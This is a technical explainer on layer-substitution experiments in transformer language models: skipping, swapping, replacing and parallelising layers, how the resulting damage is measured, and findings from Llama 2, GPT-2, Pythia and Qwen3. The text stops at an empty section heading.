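# What layer-substitution experiments show about how transformer layers depend on their inputs

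## What a layer reads, and the ways to change it

Researchers use layer-substitution experiments to study trained transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Such a network is a stack of layers, and training fits each layer to the output of the layer just below it. Researchers give a layer a different input, such as an earlier layer's output or the output of a stack run in another order, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. They normally don't retrain the model, so the layers can't adapt. In general, layers in the middle of the stack tolerate a surprising amount of such change, while the first few and last few usually don't. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*,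 found it in Llama 2.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token in the sequence. These vectors then pass through the layers in order, and each layer modifies them. Llama 2 7B, a common subject of these experiments, has 32 layers. Layers are usually numbered from 0, starting at the bottom of the stack, next to the input.

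A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. It copies to each position a weighted mixture of what the vectors at that position and all earlier ones contain. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately.

Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream as it arrives at layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds (its update), then

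$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The symbol $h_\ell$ covers all token positions at once, one vector for each, since attention needs the earlier positions too. Applying the equation from bottom to top gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers as a plain sum, the embeddings plus every update:

$$h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

The model normalises $h_L$, multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

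Normalisation also happens inside the layers. In most current models each sublayer first rescales its input to a standard size, an arrangement that goes by the name of pre-layer normalisation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the two steps, which in the notation above are

$$a_\ell = \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad m_\ell = \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_\ell + a_\ell)), \qquad f_\ell(h_\ell) = a_\ell + m_\ell$$

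The sublayers see a normalised copy, and the stream itself stays as it was. One consequence matters for everything that follows. Doubling the whole stream would leave a layer's update practically unchanged, because the normalisation would undo the doubling. What a layer responds to is the direction of the vector, meaning the proportions between its numbers. (Some models, Pythia among them, run the two sublayers side by side, so that the MLP doesn't see its own layer's attention output. The stream equation is the same.)

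### Why another layer's input fits at all

Every $h_\ell$ has the same length, so any layer can run on any other layer's input. But in a network where each layer replaces its input with something new, training doesn't push neighbouring layers towards a common format, and a layer that received the wrong input would probably produce useless output.

In an additive stream, however, the states $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$ share every term of the sum except one, so a layer that reads the older state gets its usual input minus a single update. The sum also tends to grow with depth, so one missing term matters less in later layers. Image networks provide some evidence that additive connections are what let a network tolerate a missing update. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that ResNets, which have additive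 connections, survive the deletion of layers, whereas convolutional networks without them do not. Sun and colleagues suspect that the same holds for transformers and that residual connections lead the layers to a common representation. They propose testing this by repeating their experiments on transformers without residual connections, but they do not run the test.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, points out that although the final state is a sum of updates, adding a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer does not simply add $v$ to that state. It also changes every later update, because each is a non-linear function of a stream that now contains $v$. These changes come through the MLPs, the normalisation, and attention at other positions. A small change to one layer's input is therefore not guaranteed to produce a small change in the final state, and the effect has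 to be measured by running the model.

### Five interventions

**Read substitution** changes a layer's input and leaves the rest of the stream alone. Layer $\ell$ computes its update from a state $k$ layers out of date, and the model adds that update to the current stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_{\ell-k})$$

*CQIL* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on LLaMA-7B, one layer at a time, with many values of $k$. The formula can also be used to design new models. *Ladder-Residual* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) builds transformers in which each sublayer reads a state one sublayer old, so that a chip can start the next computation before the results of the last one have arrived from other chips. Training such a model from scratch differs from altering a finished one because the layers learn on the stale input from the start.

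A **layer skip**, or deletion, leaves the layer out:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$$

Removing layer $\ell$ permanently removes its update $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ from the stream, and the next layer receives an input it would normally never get. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) attributes the expected damage to the mismatch between the next layer's old and new inputs, while Zou and colleagues warn that removing layers can lose knowledge the model has learned.

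The two interventions tend to sound alike when described in words. Sun and colleagues introduce skipping by asking what would happen if layer 6 received layer 4's output in place of layer 5's, which describes a read substitution equally well. In both cases layer 6 reads the same state and computes the same update. But a skip removes layer 5's update from the stream that layer 7 and all later layers read, while a read substitution withholds it only from layer 6.

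An **adjacent swap**, or interchange, runs two neighbours in the opposite order, each still once:

$$h' = h_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+2} = h' + f_\ell(h')$$

The upper layer of the pair now reads a state without the lower layer's update, and the lower layer reads a state that includes the upper layer's update.

**Weight replacement** overwrites the weights of layer $\ell$ with a copy of those of layer $j$:

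$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_j(h_\ell)$$

Layer $j$'s function now runs twice and layer $\ell$'s function is lost. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, argues that researchers who call two layers "equivalent" often fail to say which test they mean. Replacement asks whether one layer can stand in for another, and interchange asks whether their order matters. (Garcia uses "swap" as an umbrella term for both, so a "swap-KL" in that paper may refer to either.)

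In **parallel execution**, $n$ consecutive layers all read the same earlier state, and the model combines their updates:

$$h_{\ell+n} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell) + f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell) + \dots + f_{\ell+n-1}(h_\ell)$$

For $n = 2$ this is identical to a read substitution with $k = 1$ in the upper layer. In larger groups, the input is one layer further out of date for each successive layer, so the last one reads a state $n-1$ layers old. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, with summed updates, so that the layers can run at the same time on separate processors. Sun and colleagues average the layers' outputs instead. This keeps the stream but divides the combined update by $n$, so their figures reflect smaller updates as well as older inputs and are not directly comparable with those for the summed version.

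### The arithmetic on a toy model

A two-layer model whose stream is a single number is enough to separate these effects. The stream starts at 10. Layer 1 adds a tenth of its input, $f_1(h) = 0.1h$, and layer 2 adds a fifth of its input, $f_2(h) = 0.2h$.

| Run | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 + 1 = 11, then 11 + 0.2 × 11 | 13.2 |
| Layer 2 reads the old input | 11 + 0.2 × 10 | 13.0 |
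| Skip layer 1 | 10 + 0.2 × 10 | 12.0 |
| Layer 2 becomes a copy of layer 1 | 11 + 0.1 × 11 | 12.1 |
| Swap | 10 + 2 = 12, then 12 + 0.1 × 12 | 13.2 |
| Parallel, summed | 10 + 1 + 2 | 13.0 |
| Parallel, averaged | (11 + 12) / 2 | 11.5 |

Skipping layer 1 costs 1.2. Of this, 1.0 is layer 1's missing update, and 0.2 is the amount by which layer 2's update shrinks because it reads 10 and not 11. The read substitution costs only that 0.2. For real layers the corresponding quantity is

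$$f_2(h + f_1(h)) - f_2(h)$$

which is whatever layer 2 does differently because layer 1 ran first. This is why read substitution is the cleanest of the five for asking how much one layer depends on another. The other interventions either remove a layer's work or change several readings together.

The swap gives 13.2 again because both layers just multiply the stream, by 1.1 and by 1.2, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Real layers may not commute in this way. Suppose layer 1 instead adds 1 whatever it reads. The normal run still ends at 13.2, but the swapped run goes from 10 to 12 to 13.0. In real models, swapping adjacent layers in the middle of the stack has only a mild effect. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations in the model commute, but add that this needs more experiments.

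The toy model also shows a limit of that evidence. In the original version, layer 2 adds 0.2 more when it runs after layer 1, and layer 1 adds 0.2 more when it runs after layer 2. Each layer depends on the other, but swapping them leaves the total unchanged because it removes the first 0.2 and adds the second. So a harmless swap could mean either that the layers don't depend on each other or that their dependences cancel. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in a stream with thousands of dimensions, but partial cancellation is possible.

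The toy model has no normalisation and no directions. In a real model, normalisation removes differences in overall scale, so a layer that received an input of size 10 instead of 11, with all proportions unchanged, would compute the same update. The damage comes from updates that change the vector's direction. Some may also come from states so unlike anything in training that the layer's response to them means little, an objection that matters most for the earliest layers.

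### How to measure the damage

Researchers use four main measures, and some papers disagree only because they use different ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates distance metrics, which compare the altered model with the original, from capability metrics, which compare the altered model's answers with the correct ones.

**KL divergence** is a distance. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the altered model gives it $q(v)$, then

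$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as the altered model assigns tiny probabilities to tokens that the original favoured. Papers usually report an average over many tokens or prompts, which can hide bad cases. When Garcia tested replacement on all pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium with 100 prompts, the most interchangeable pair, layers 4 and 5, had a mean KL of 0.036 and a maximum of 0.25, about seven times as much. KL also doesn't show whether a change made the predictions better or worse. Csordás and colleagues sometimes use the ordinary distance between the two probability vectors because it made their plots clearer, so those numbers can't be compared directly with KL values from other papers.

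**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad and colleagues call it relative accuracy, which is slightly misleading because the original model's top-ranked token may be wrong. The measure is easy to interpret but very coarse. For example, with only two possible tokens, if the original model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the altered model reverses these, the models disagree even though the KL is below 0.001. If the first token's probability instead falls from 0.99 to 0.51, they still agree even though the KL is about 0.62.

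The same KL also doesn't always correspond to the same number of changed top choices. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations and finds that how often the top choice changes follows a power law in the square root of KL, but the level depends on the text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, and the same average KL means fewer changed choices than on ordinary prose.

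**Perplexity** is a capability metric, the exponential of the average loss on the true next token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Calvo González and colleagues measure 6.2 for the unaltered Llama 2 7B. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and a model can keep predicting them after it loses an ability that few tokens require. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) summarises a result from LLM-KICK, a benchmark for compressed models, in which some methods that prune individual weights caused models to lose over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while perplexity stayed reasonable. Perplexity can also miss such losses in layer experiments, though the size of the gap may not carry over, because those pruning methods leave all the layers in place.

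Researchers also typically compute these three measures on fixed text, where the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every step. A wrong prediction at one position therefore can't cause errors at later positions, as it can in free generation.

**Benchmark scores** come closer to use. Sun and colleagues rescale each one so that tests of different difficulty can share a plot:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{full model} - \text{chance}}$$

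A score of 0 then matches random guessing, and 1 matches the unaltered model. The reported score is the median over several tests, so one odd result has little effect on it, but it can also hide the collapse of a single skill. An altered model can score 1 and still give different answers, because it may lose some correct answers and gain as many others.

The measured effect of pruning also depends on the format of the test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) asks pruned models the same questions in two forms and finds that aggressive pruning often leaves them able to pick an answer from a list but unable to produce it themselves. Fluent output is also weak evidence that a pruned model has kept its other abilities. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain layers from Qwen and Llama models caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding but left the quality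 of the generated text largely intact.

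## Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours

The simplest way to test how much a model depends on a layer is to delete it. In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised for publication in 2025), Lad and colleagues delete each layer in turn and, in a separate test, swap each layer with its neighbour, both without retraining the model. Each run covers one million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and testing every layer of one model takes about eight hours per intervention.

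The paper studies 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The main plots of deletions and swaps cover GPT-2 and Pythia, while the other families appear mostly in supporting measurements, such as the size of each MLP's output. The best-known results in this area therefore come largely from two families, released in 2019 and 2023.

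These two families also differ in ways that could affect the outcome. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and may train the remaining parts to work without them. GPT-2 XL also has 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B, a model of about the same size, has 24. Each layer of a deeper model probably does a smaller share of the work, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences, if any, accounts for GPT-2's greater redundancy.

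### Sensitive ends and a tolerant middle

Models with one layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped keep 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. This range describes the ordinary case, because it can't include changes to the first layer, which make predictions collapse.

Whether 95% is a lot depends on the use. Suppose a model writes its own text, always picking its top-ranked token, and each pick has an independent 5% chance of changing. Then only about 36% of 20-token continuations would come out the same as before. At 72% agreement, almost none would. (Independence is a crude assumption. The changes probably cluster at positions where the original model was nearly undecided, and a different word isn't necessarily a worse one.)

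The first layer is the clearest exception to this tolerance. Deleting it or swapping it with its neighbour is catastrophic in every model, and the output has high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Measuring entropy helps distinguish this failure from one where the model confidently predicts the same token everywhere, since KL divergence would be large in both cases.

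Swapping the first two layers also damages the model, even though the first layer still runs, one step late. The damage therefore can't come only from losing the first layer's update. Either the second layer produces something harmful when it reads raw embeddings, or the first layer no longer works properly on a stream that the second has already changed. The swap doesn't show which of these happens. Part of what the first layers do seems to be detokenization, which combines pieces of words into representations of whole words and phrases.

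Swapping the last two layers has less uniform effects across models. It breaks some of them, again with high-entropy output, but GPT-2 models keep much of their predictive power. Elsewhere in the paper, Lad and colleagues write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, without exempting GPT-2. Garcia's weight-replacement tests on GPT-2 Medium don't resolve this, because he reports contradictory results for the last two layers. He writes that every pair involving the last layer has a KL above 2.0, but also that layers 0 and 1 are the only neighbours above 0.10.

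In the middle layers, both interventions do much less damage than at either end, and swaps do less than deletions. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the averages may hide damage for particular kinds of token.

### Individual layers in newer models

Garcia comes closest to repeating these tests on newer models, though he designed his experiments to compare methods of choosing which layers to prune. For example, he measures how much swapping each pair of adjacent layers changes the output of Llama-3.1-8B, but reports single deletions only for layers selected by a pruning method or at random. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

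| Model (layers, original perplexity) | Deleted layer | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24, 19.19) | 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% |
| | 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% |
| | 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32, 8.31) | 2 | 10.31 | 24.1% |
| | 3 | 9.99 | 20.2% |
| | 11 | 9.07 | 9.2% |
| | 25 | 9.07 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (36, 12.09) | 1 | 14.88 | 23.0% |
| | 6 | 21.07 | 73.9% |
| | 7 | 13.28 | 9.6% |
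| | 10 | 12.91 | 6.6% |
| | 17 | 12.42 | 2.5% |
| | 32 | 13.47 | 11.2% |

Most of these results fit the earlier pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layer 2 or 3 does more than twice as much damage as deleting layer 11 or 25. In Qwen3-8B, the least damaging deletion in the table is almost exactly in the middle. But none of these tests deletes the very first or very last layer by itself, so they don't show whether the ends of these models are as fragile as Pythia's. The 8B figures also come from only 5,000 words of text, so small differences between them probably don't mean much.

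Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is an exception to the pattern in which deleting layers near either end does more damage than deleting those between them. Deleting it does about three times as much damage as deleting layer 1 and nearly eight times as much as deleting layer 7. Layer 6 also looks unusual in the weight-replacement tests, where three of the 35 adjacent pairs gave no finite KL in one direction and two of those three include layer 6 (the other is layers 0 and 1). A smooth curve of damage by depth can therefore miss a single layer on which a particular model relies heavily.

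The effects of separate deletions aren't additive either. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium together raises perplexity by 22.3%, whereas the three single increases sum to 17.0%. Some of that gap is compounding, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Three independent additions to the loss would raise perplexity by 18.0%, so the remaining four points or so come from interaction between the deletions. Interaction can also reduce the damage. Deleting layers 1 and 2 of Qwen3-8B raises its perplexity to 63.2, but deleting layer 3 as well lowers it to 25.6. A plausible explanation is that layer 3 responds so badly to the state it receives without layers 1 and 2 that the model does better without it.

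*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) extends this work to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models and Qwen3.8-27B, but it removes several layers at once and then fits a correction to make up for them, so its results describe repaired models. Gemma 3 uses more than one type of attention, and at first the researchers' code gave some layers the wrong type when layers were removed or moved. If this bug had remained, the tests would have mixed the effect of a layer's position with the effect of the wrong attention.

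No one seems to have published a test of every single-layer deletion and every adjacent swap on a much larger model. Lad and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights, and it's unclear whether the same pattern would hold in them. Outsiders can't run these tests on closed commercial models because they don't have the weights.

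### What a harmless swap implies

Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of middle swaps as a sign that some operations commute, but in the toy model a swap was harmless only because two dependences cancelled. The general case takes a little algebra. Call the lower layer 1 and the upper layer 2, and let $h$ be the stream that arrives at the pair. Define

$$D_2 = f_2(h + f_1(h)) - f_2(h), \qquad D_1 = f_1(h + f_2(h)) - f_1(h)$$

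$D_2$ is the dependence that a read substitution isolates, and $D_1$ is the same quantity with the roles exchanged. In the normal order the pair adds $f_1(h) + f_2(h) + D_2$ to the stream. In the swapped order it adds $f_1(h) + f_2(h) + D_1$. The swap therefore changes the stream by

$$D_1 - D_2$$

while deleting layer 1 changes it by $-f_1(h) - D_2$.

This explains why swaps are usually milder than deletions. For small updates, $D_2$ is approximately $J_2 f_1(h)$, where the Jacobian matrix $J_2$ describes how strongly layer 2's update responds to a small change in its input. If layer 2 responds weakly, $D_2$ is only a fraction of $f_1(h)$, whereas a deletion loses all of $f_1(h)$. Garcia makes a similar estimate, under simplifying assumptions, to explain why swaps do less harm than weight replacement. The estimate does not guarantee that swaps are milder for layers that respond strongly,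 which may well include the first layers.

Garcia's results allow a rough comparison of the two interventions. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 produces a KL of 0.001, while deleting layer 25 raises perplexity by 9.2%, an extra loss of about 0.088 per token. The two quantities are comparable because KL is the extra loss the altered model would have on text sampled from the original. By this measure, the deletion increases loss nearly 90 times as much as the swap. In Pythia-1.4B, the best swap, of layers 19 and 20, has a KL of 0.023, and deleting the single layer chosen using the swap scores increases loss about four times as much. These ratios are approximate because Garcia used different texts for the swaps and the deletions.

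Two layers can commute even if the dependence term $D_2$ is large, provided $D_1$ cancels it. This contradicts Garcia's further claim that if two layers commute, $D_2$ must be small, so that each layer's contribution is approximately independent of the other's. In the extreme case, exchanging two identical layers changes nothing, even if the second depends heavily on what the first has done. The experiment also doesn't establish that $D_1$ equals $D_2$ exactly, because researchers measure the final predictions, and later layers may be unaffected by any difference or partly correct it.

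An appendix to Lad and colleagues' paper has more direct evidence. They swap neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and record what each MLP and attention sublayer writes to the residual stream. They compare each moved sublayer's output with its own output in the normal position, and with the output of the sublayer whose position it has taken. Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

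In general, a moved sublayer's output stays close to what it was before the move. The exception is the MLPs in roughly the first half of the stack, after the opening layers. When one of these MLPs moves one place earlier, its output is more like that of the MLP it displaced than like its own usual output. Its update depends on its position, so these layers can't be fully independent. The swaps are perhaps harmless there because neighbouring layers produce similar outputs when they get similar input.

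In the second half, the MLPs keep writing in their usual direction after being moved, and that direction is nearly perpendicular to what their neighbours write, so they behave much more like independent layers. Attention in the second half becomes more sensitive to its position in the layer order in Pythia, but more redundant in GPT-2. The claim that "some operations commute" is therefore probably true, but it covers at least two cases, neighbours that overlap and neighbours that barely interact.

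A layer can be essential even if swapping it with a neighbour does not change the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swaps that change the output least are in layers 22 to 26, and Garcia chose layers 24, 25 and 26 for deletion using the swap scores. Deleting them raised perplexity by 40.3%, about as much as deleting a random set, layers 14, 19 and 22, which raised it by 40.4%. In Qwen3-8B, the swap scores were a good guide to which layers could be deleted with little rise in perplexity, so their usefulness for choosing deletions depends on the model.

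### Blocks of similar layers

Researchers can also look for groups of layers without altering the model, by comparing the states that different layers produce. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run $n$ inputs through the model and stack the states at one layer into a matrix $X$, with one row per input, and those at another layer into a matrix $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of CKA is

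$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of states leaves it unchanged.

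In a grid comparing every layer with every other, high values form blocks along the diagonal, each covering a run of consecutive layers with similar states. This pattern supports the division of the stack into regions, and observing it doesn't require damaging the model. It's also one of the observations behind Lad and colleagues' hypothesis that inference happens in stages.

However, neighbouring layers have high CKA partly because they share almost the whole residual stream. Suppose the stream is a single number, and a layer adds an update that is uncorrelated with it and has a tenth of its variance. The CKA between the states before and after is then $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, even though everything the layer added was new. So the edges of the blocks are more informative than the high values inside them.

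Garcia's replacement test on GPT-2 Medium also groups layers into blocks, based on the model's output. Most replacements within layers 3 to 12 give a KL divergence below 0.10, and layers 0 to 2 and 13 to 23 fall outside this group. This is better evidence of similar function than CKA, because the test runs the model with one layer in another's place.

Garcia used CKA to choose which layers of Qwen3-8B to delete, and it did worse than random choice. Deleting CKA's first choice, layer 7, made the model 9.6% worse, compared with 6.6% for a randomly chosen layer and 2.5% for the layer with the best swap score. With three layers deleted, the figures were 24.3%, 17.2% and 10.2%. Garcia made only one random draw for each comparison, so CKA may not be worse than random choice in general, but in this model similar states were a poor guide to which layers could be deleted with little harm.

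## Skipping, reordering and repeating the whole middle of the stack

A model with one layer deleted still runs nearly all of its layers in their trained order. Sun and colleagues make much larger changes by skipping, reversing, shuffling or repeating a whole block of middle layers at once. The block ranges from a single layer to almost the entire stack.

They first test whether layer 6 can use layer 4's output. In Llama 2 7B, they skip each layer in turn and, separately, swap each layer with the next. They then score the model on LAMBADA, which tests whether it can predict a word from a long passage. Skipping an early layer is catastrophic, but the model still performs fairly well when a middle layer is skipped or swapped, which is the pattern Lad and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Pythia.

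Sun and colleagues base the larger experiments on an analogy between the middle layers and a line of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes or none. If all the painters use the same conventions, one of them can work on a canvas taken from earlier in the line, and the group could also paint in another order or all at once. Sun and colleagues use the analogy to suggest hypotheses to test, not as a theory.

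### Six ways to run the middle

The altered block is always in the centre of the stack. In Llama 2 7B it starts as layer 16 alone and grows by one layer on each side, from 1 layer to 3, 5 and eventually 31. $M$ is the number of layers in the block, and $h$ is the state that enters it. The weights stay frozen, and the variants differ only in what happens inside the block.

| Variant | What runs inside the block |
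|---|---|
| Skip | Nothing; $h$ goes straight to the first layer above the block |
| Middle repeat | The centre layer, $M$ times, in place of all the others |
| Reverse | All $M$ layers once, from top to bottom |
| Random order | All $M$ layers once, shuffled; the score is an average over 10 shuffles |
| Parallel | All $M$ layers on the same $h$; the model averages their outputs |
| Looped parallel | The parallel step three times, each pass starting from the previous average |

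Sun and colleagues test Llama 2 on LAMBADA, ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K, and plot the median of the normalised scores. They give most results as curves, so the ranking of the variants is more reliable than any single value read from them.

Looped parallel does the least damage, followed by random order, reverse, parallel and skip. Middle repeat is by far the worst. As the block grows, its score falls quickly to the level of random guessing, while the other five scores decline gradually.

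The comparison between reversing a block and skipping it is probably the most informative. Both give the layers above the block an unfamiliar input, but skipping removes all $M$ updates, while reversing still adds $M$ updates, each computed from a state that the layer never received in training. Reversing does less damage than skipping. If its updates were only noise, it would do more, since skipping adds no noise. So the middle layers evidently still do something useful with input from the wrong part of the stack, which is a stronger claim than that the model can work without them.

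Models perform better with their middle layers in random order than in reverse order. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversing a block puts every pair of its layers in the wrong order, while shuffling it leaves about half the pairs in the right order. This is plausible, but reversing also moves the layers further. In a block of $M$ layers, the average layer moves about $M/2$ places when the block is reversed and about $M/3$ when it is shuffled, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of distance.

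The shape of the curves is similarly hard to interpret. The block grows outwards from the centre, so a larger block contains more layers and also reaches closer to the sensitive ends. Either could cause a steep drop at large $M$.

### What looping the parallel layers adds

Sun and colleagues tried looping because some layers might contribute only when they get suitable input. In the analogy, a painter who adds wheels needs to see a car first. If all the layers run at once, the wheel painter sees no car on the first pass but might see one on the second. Looping helped, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the block, except for the two largest blocks.

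But the averaging predicts the same thing. One parallel pass produces

$$h + \frac{1}{M} \sum_i f_i(h)$$

If the updates stayed about the same from one pass to the next, $R$ passes would produce roughly

$$h + \frac{R}{M} \sum_i f_i(h)$$

and the full sum would return at $R = M$. A best $R$ that grows in proportion to $M$ is therefore what one would expect even if no layer ever needed to see another's work. Both effects may be present. Summing the outputs in a single pass, and comparing that with the looped version, would help to separate them.

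With $M = 15$, ordinary parallel execution does better than skipping the layers, even though averaging gives the model only a fifteenth of their summed update. At that size it also takes about half as long as the normal model, if the hardware has enough memory to run the layers together.

### Other models

Skipping has much the same effect in Llama 2 13B and 70B, which have 40 and 80 layers, as long as one compares the same percentage of skipped layers. Sun and colleagues ran only the skip test on these larger models. (A short round of fine-tuning on ARC helped the 7B model when fewer than 30% of its layers were missing and hurt it beyond that.)

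Mistral 7B gives similar results. Pythia 6.9B is less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Tolerance for reordering therefore varies between model families, and two of the models that show it most clearly, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, have nearly the same architecture.

The other main model tested is BERT-Large, an older model with 24 layers and 340 million parameters. It is an encoder, so it reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. Looped parallel is again the best variant and middle repeat the worst. The BERT results need more caution, because the standard procedure for its benchmark, GLUE, includes fine-tuning, which gave the model a chance to adapt to the changed arrangement of its layers. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran a version that trained only an added output layer. In both versions, looped parallel sometimes scored higher than the unaltered BERT.

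### Why repeating one layer is worse than removing the block

Filling a gap with a working layer is, surprisingly, much worse than leaving the gap empty. To investigate why, Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama 2 7B under both changes, using a block of five layers. When they skipped the block, the pattern of similarity between layers stayed like that of the full model. When they repeated the centre layer in its place, the hidden states drifted apart, and their variance grew sharply in the model's last two layers. They conclude that repetition pushes the hidden states out of the space that the middle layers share. In the painter analogy, one painter keeps adding wheels until the canvas is unlike any that the later painters have received.

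The geometry of the residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose each of five layers adds an update of length 1, and the updates are at right angles to one another. Together they move the stream by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Five copies of the same update, all pointing the same way, move it by 5, and the whole movement is along one direction. Normalisation can't undo this change of direction. Skipping the block moves the stream by 0 and leaves it in a state that is only five layers out of date. (Real updates lie between these extremes. A repeated layer also reads a slightly different stream each time, so its updates won't be exact copies.)

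Middle repeat, which replaces the middle layers with copies of one of them, works much worse than skipping those layers. If the middle layers all did roughly the same job, the copies would be decent substitutes, so the layers must do different things, even though they can use one another's output.

### The evidence for a shared representation

Sun and colleagues argue that the middle layers share a representation space, separate from those of the first few and last few layers. Their evidence is the skipping results and the cosine similarity between the hidden states at every pair of layers, averaged over the benchmarks. In Llama 2 7B, the middle layers form one large group with highly similar hidden states, and even the fourth layer from the bottom resembles the fourth from the top. The layers of Llama 2 13B fall into four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one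 or two layers.

The same comparison in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters used 100 samples from LAMBADA. Clear boundaries between the groups appear by 70 million parameters, and the final group is a single layer at every size. It is less clear how the first group grows, because the appendix describes it both as taking up a smaller share of the stack in larger models and as growing in proportion to the number of layers.

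Cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own. Like CKA, it is high for neighbouring layers because they share the residual stream, and a large component common to all states can make unrelated ones look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) lists the failure to subtract the mean among the main weaknesses of cosine comparisons between layers.

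It also objects that cosine similarity depends on the order of the coordinates, so two layers with the same content in shuffled coordinates would look different. This is arguably an advantage for layer substitution. A layer couldn't use its usual input if the coordinates were shuffled, so a measure that ignores shuffling would overstate how compatible the layers are.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that low similarity is better evidence against a shared space than high similarity is for one. They put more weight on the finding that the similarity groups in Llama 2 7B line up with the layers that tolerate skipping and switching. The reordering results seem to be stronger evidence still, since they show layers making useful contributions from each other's states. These results mean that the states in the middle are similar enough in format for a layer to work with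 a state from elsewhere in the block, but not that they all contain the same information.

### Mathematics suffers first

Reversing the middle layers, skipping them or running them in parallel lowers scores on GSM8K and ARC faster than scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the layers run in parallel, scores on every benchmark except GSM8K decline gradually.

In one example, Sun and colleagues ran only the three centre layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel and had the model work out the total cost of three sets of clothes. The altered model still set up the right multiplications but got the products wrong. It gave 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126.

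Sun and colleagues infer that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do. They compare a semantic task to a collage and a reasoning task to a precise architectural drawing. If they are right, the model does some reasoning steps in sequence within a single pass through the stack.

The pattern fits this reading but doesn't establish it. GSM8K and ARC are also among the hardest hit when a block is skipped, which leaves the remaining layers in their trained order, so these tasks may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution in which one wrong digit spoils the answer, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande only require it to prefer one option over another. This difference in format can't be the whole explanation, because ARC is multiple-choice too. Better evidence would be a task on which reordering does unusually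 large damage compared with skipping the same layers.

### Running a block twice

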